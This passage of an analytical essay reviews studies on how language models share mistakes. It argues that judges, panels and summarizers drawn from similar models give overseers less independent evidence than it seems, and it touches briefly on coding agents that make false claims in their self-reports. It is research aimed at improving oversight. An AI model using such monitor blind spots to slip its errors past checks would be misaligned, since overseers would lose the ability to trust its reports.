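| Hugging Face pair | Same wrong answer | Excess over the random rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer, same architecture | 54.0% | 41.3 points |
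| Different developer, same architecture | 47.4% | 34.7 points |
| Different developer, different architecture | 39.8% | 27.1 points |

Using a model from a different developer therefore leaves 84 per cent of the excess agreement, and using one that also has a different architecture leaves 66 per cent. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, so switching developers leaves about 93 per cent. The Helm data did not consistently include architectures, which companies often keep secret.

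The regression also included several features that the paper reports only in an appendix: each model's size and generation, the difference in size between the two models, and whether each is a mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token). Only the difference in size had much effect, with agreement falling by about two points for each standard deviation of difference. A much smaller summarizer might therefore share slightly fewer of the agent's mistakes, but it would probably make more mistakes of its own.

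The 7.6-point figure for architecture probably underestimates the effect of a shared base model. The architecture label is the name of the software class that runs the model, and the class for Llama also covers some Falcon and DeepSeek models, which other companies trained. Many pairs with the "same architecture" therefore have different base models.

### Why more accurate models agree more

In the regression, more accurate models also agreed with each other more often, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, it predicts that two models one standard deviation above average accuracy will give the same wrong answer about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for two models one standard deviation below average.

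Developers may be converging on similar training data and methods, but stronger models could also make the same mistakes more often without any shared training. A weak model may guess at random, and two random guesses among three wrong options match a third of the time. A stronger model rules out the implausible options and tends to pick the most plausible wrong one. If two models each choose the most plausible wrong option 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time, they match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66.

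Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, though some may be closer to the truth. Errors in the answer key could also add to the count of shared mistakes, because two models that both give the right answer would be marked wrong together.

A plausible but wrong summary of a change record often describes what the programmer meant the change to do, such as "creates the missing tables" in the earlier database example.

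### Judges that share a model's mistakes

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the key for marking another's. The judge credits every answer that matches its own, so:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The judge gets 55 of those 60 right and five wrong. On another 15 questions, both are wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to nine of the 15, they agree on 55 + 9 = 64 questions, and the judge credits the model with 64 correct answers. If they match on only five, as they would by chance with four options, the five wrong answers the judge accepts offset the five correct answers it rejects, and the score is 60.

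On the leaderboards, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. This can happen whenever the judge and the model make the same mistake, whether or not the judge favors the model's style, so it differs from the self-preference discussed earlier.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern with a different measure of similarity, called CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

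κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two models give the same answer, whether right or wrong. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Expected agreement is about 0.65 (0.8² + 0.2² ÷ 3) for two models that are each 80 per cent accurate on four-option questions. If the models agree on 76 per cent of questions, κ is about 0.31. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two nearly undecided models do not count as completely disagreeing when their top answers differ.

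Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. They measured similarity between models separately, using multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and controlling for accuracy weakened this relationship but did not remove it (partial correlations 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

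A summarizer that has to assess whether a fix works is in much the same position as these judges, because it must rely on its own understanding of the code. If it only has to list the commands the agent ran, it can take them from the log. Shared misconceptions should therefore matter more for claims about what a change achieves than for claims about what the agent did.

### Confident errors and forecasts

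*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines whether different models consistently make the same mistakes. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level questions, and sampled each model's answers many times. The table uses each model's most common answer to each question. The expected rate accounts for each model's tendency to favor certain answer letters.

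| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess for Opus was not statistically significant, and Ding calls the whole comparison exploratory. The models repeated most of these shared wrong answers from sample to sample. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong, and on one of these they all chose D when the key was B. Ding suspects that a few of the keys are faulty.

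Running the same summarizer several times may be a poor way to catch its errors. In Ding's main test, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of the GPQA cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of them.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports even stronger overlap in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 resolved questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

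That conclusion is too strong, because the measure can produce high correlations even between forecasters who share no knowledge or misconceptions about the questions. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and give forecasts that vary independently around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If half the outcomes are "yes", the correlation between their errors is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

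A smaller test by Kim and colleagues has a similar weakness. Twenty models rated how well résumés suited jobs, and the errors of models from different developers had a correlation of about 0.65. The researchers defined an error as the difference from a human rating, so any mistake in that rating appears as an error shared by all the models.

### Patterns created by the test

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) shows that a test's format can also make models' errors look related. Ali looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together more often than differences in overall skill would explain. Each model answered 500 questions four times, with the options moved to different letters each time.

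The strongest grouping followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question. It depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81 per cent of the time when the options were in their original order. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders of the options. The remaining grouping was barely detectable and depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates. One of these pairs was Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B.

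This does not refute Kim and colleagues, because Ali recorded only whether each answer was right, not which wrong option the model chose, and treated overlap due to general difficulty as part of the baseline. Letter preferences do not explain Ding's result either, because Ding's expected rates already account for them.

Ali also ran single models repeatedly on the same questions. Grouping appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples, but not when the software drew each answer independently. One model copied the answer letters from the examples. Models that write prose summaries could similarly copy wording from a shared prompt. If a company gives all its summarizers a sample summary that ends "all tests pass", several models might repeat the phrase for reasons unrelated to their base models.

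### Code review by the same model or another

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 competition problems, then review their own and each other's drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. It returned a final program, which the researchers checked with hidden tests.

| Writer | Drafts that passed | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
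|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When a different model reviewed the code, GPT-5.5's programs improved but Claude's got worse. GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's drafts and broke 13 that had worked. The reviewer's ability therefore seems to matter a great deal, but the table alone does not show whether using a different model as the reviewer also matters.

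The published counts allow a rough test. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 faulty drafts, of which Claude left seven unrepaired and GPT-5.5 left 12. Claude wrote ten faulty drafts, and each reviewer left seven unrepaired. For each writer, one can take the share of faults that remain after it reviews itself, subtract the share that remain after the other model's review, and average the two differences:

½ × [(12 ÷ 33 − 7 ÷ 33) + (7 ÷ 10 − 7 ÷ 10)] ≈ 0.08

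If Claude were simply the better reviewer, the first difference would be positive and the second negative, and they would roughly cancel. The result of eight points suggests that models miss slightly more of their own faults. But with only ten faulty Claude drafts, one more repair by either reviewer would have moved the result by five points, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

A reviewer in this experiment could also have solved the problem from scratch without finding the draft's errors, whereas a summarizer has to describe the draft as it is.

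Song's reviewers had to list planted errors. Of the 150 errors, a fresh Claude session found 56 and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had 35 in common, and both missed 65. Together they found 85, compared with about 96 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses works out at about 0.31.

The errors found by two Claude sessions overlapped only a little more than those found by Claude and GPT-5.4. On average, 52 per cent of the errors found by either Claude session were found by both, compared with 46 per cent for Claude and GPT-5.4. These shares also depend on how many errors each reviewer finds, so the six-point difference only roughly measures the effect of changing the model.

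A different model can also introduce its own errors. Song used a keyword search to classify 1,995 false alarms from the other developers' models and attributed 136 of them to reviews that described real features or tools as nonexistent. Nobody checked this classification by hand. A summarizer without information about a recent library might similarly err against the agent by reporting a valid call as a mistake.

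### How many votes a panel is worth

If one summary is unreliable, a company could request several and go with the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent evidence such a panel provides:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation]

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even a very large panel would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent judges.

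The panel of nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

Kohli found that uneven difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of the shortfall, which seems to count against Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of why separate programs fail together. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item, which could miss items that are easy for people but hard for every model.

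Two other studies had similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested a panel of ten open-weight judges.

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.21 (from the formula) | 3.5 |

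*SynthAVE* gives the clearest comparison of model families. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, three judges from one family would count as about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families as about 1.8. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the shared errors could not be explained simply by family, prompt style or training seed, though family made a clear difference on one dataset.

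A panel can still be useful, since the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. But a user who receives matching summaries from three companies' models should not treat them as independent confirmations.

### Why these figures cannot be used for summaries

Nobody has shown that either correlation from *SynthAVE* applies to summaries, but the earlier formula for joint errors shows what each would imply. If the agent is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and the summary in 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.53 would make the summary wrong on 42 per cent of the agent's errors. A correlation of 0.34 would make it wrong on 30 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent if the errors were independent. Switching to a model from a different family would then remove about a third of the excess over independent errors.

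The 42.3 and 60 per cent from Kim and colleagues are even less suitable, because they are not correlations. They show how often two models match when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Consider two pairs of models, with each model wrong on 20 of 100 questions:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 60% |
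| Error correlation *r* | 0 | 0.375 |

Both pairs would look the same by Kim and colleagues' measure, although the first pair's errors are independent.

Other figures in their appendix allow a rough estimate of *r*. An average Helm pair from different developers gave the same answer to 69.0 per cent of all questions, and to 24.0 per cent of those that at least one of them got wrong. The models therefore disagreed on 31.0 per cent of all questions, which is 76.0 per cent of those that at least one got wrong, so at least one was wrong on about 41 per cent. They gave the same wrong answer to 24.0 per cent of these, or about 10 per cent of all questions. Since they matched on 60.2 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, both must have been wrong on about 16 per cent. Each model's error rate is then about 29 per cent, and *r* is about 0.4. The same calculation gives about 0.45 for an average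 Hugging Face pair with different developers and architectures. It treats averages over many pairs as if they described one typical pair, but the results are close to Kohli's 0.39.

Even a correct *r* from an exam applies to two models answering the same question from the same information. An agent and a summarizer have different tasks and often different evidence, and a summary can leave a question unanswered. These differences could make the correlation lower than for exams, but names and comments in the diff could mislead both models and make it higher.

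Researchers could measure this by extending the test proposed earlier, in which a person notes whether a summary written without the self-report repeats the agent's false claims. They would need at least two agents from different model families and summarizers built on the same models, with each summarizer reading both agents' records. They could then use the code review calculation above to check whether a summarizer repeats more of the errors made by the agent that shares its model than its general reliability would predict.

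Ten faulty examples are far too few to detect an eight-percentage-point effect. If summaries repeat about a fifth of the false claims, detecting it with 80 per cent power would take roughly 200 false claims from each agent, and more if many came from the same sessions.

To separate the effect of a shared base model from that of a shared developer, researchers could compare two summarizers, one that another organisation built on the agent's base model and one that the agent's developer built on a different base. Open-weight models make this possible because different organisations often fine-tune the same base.
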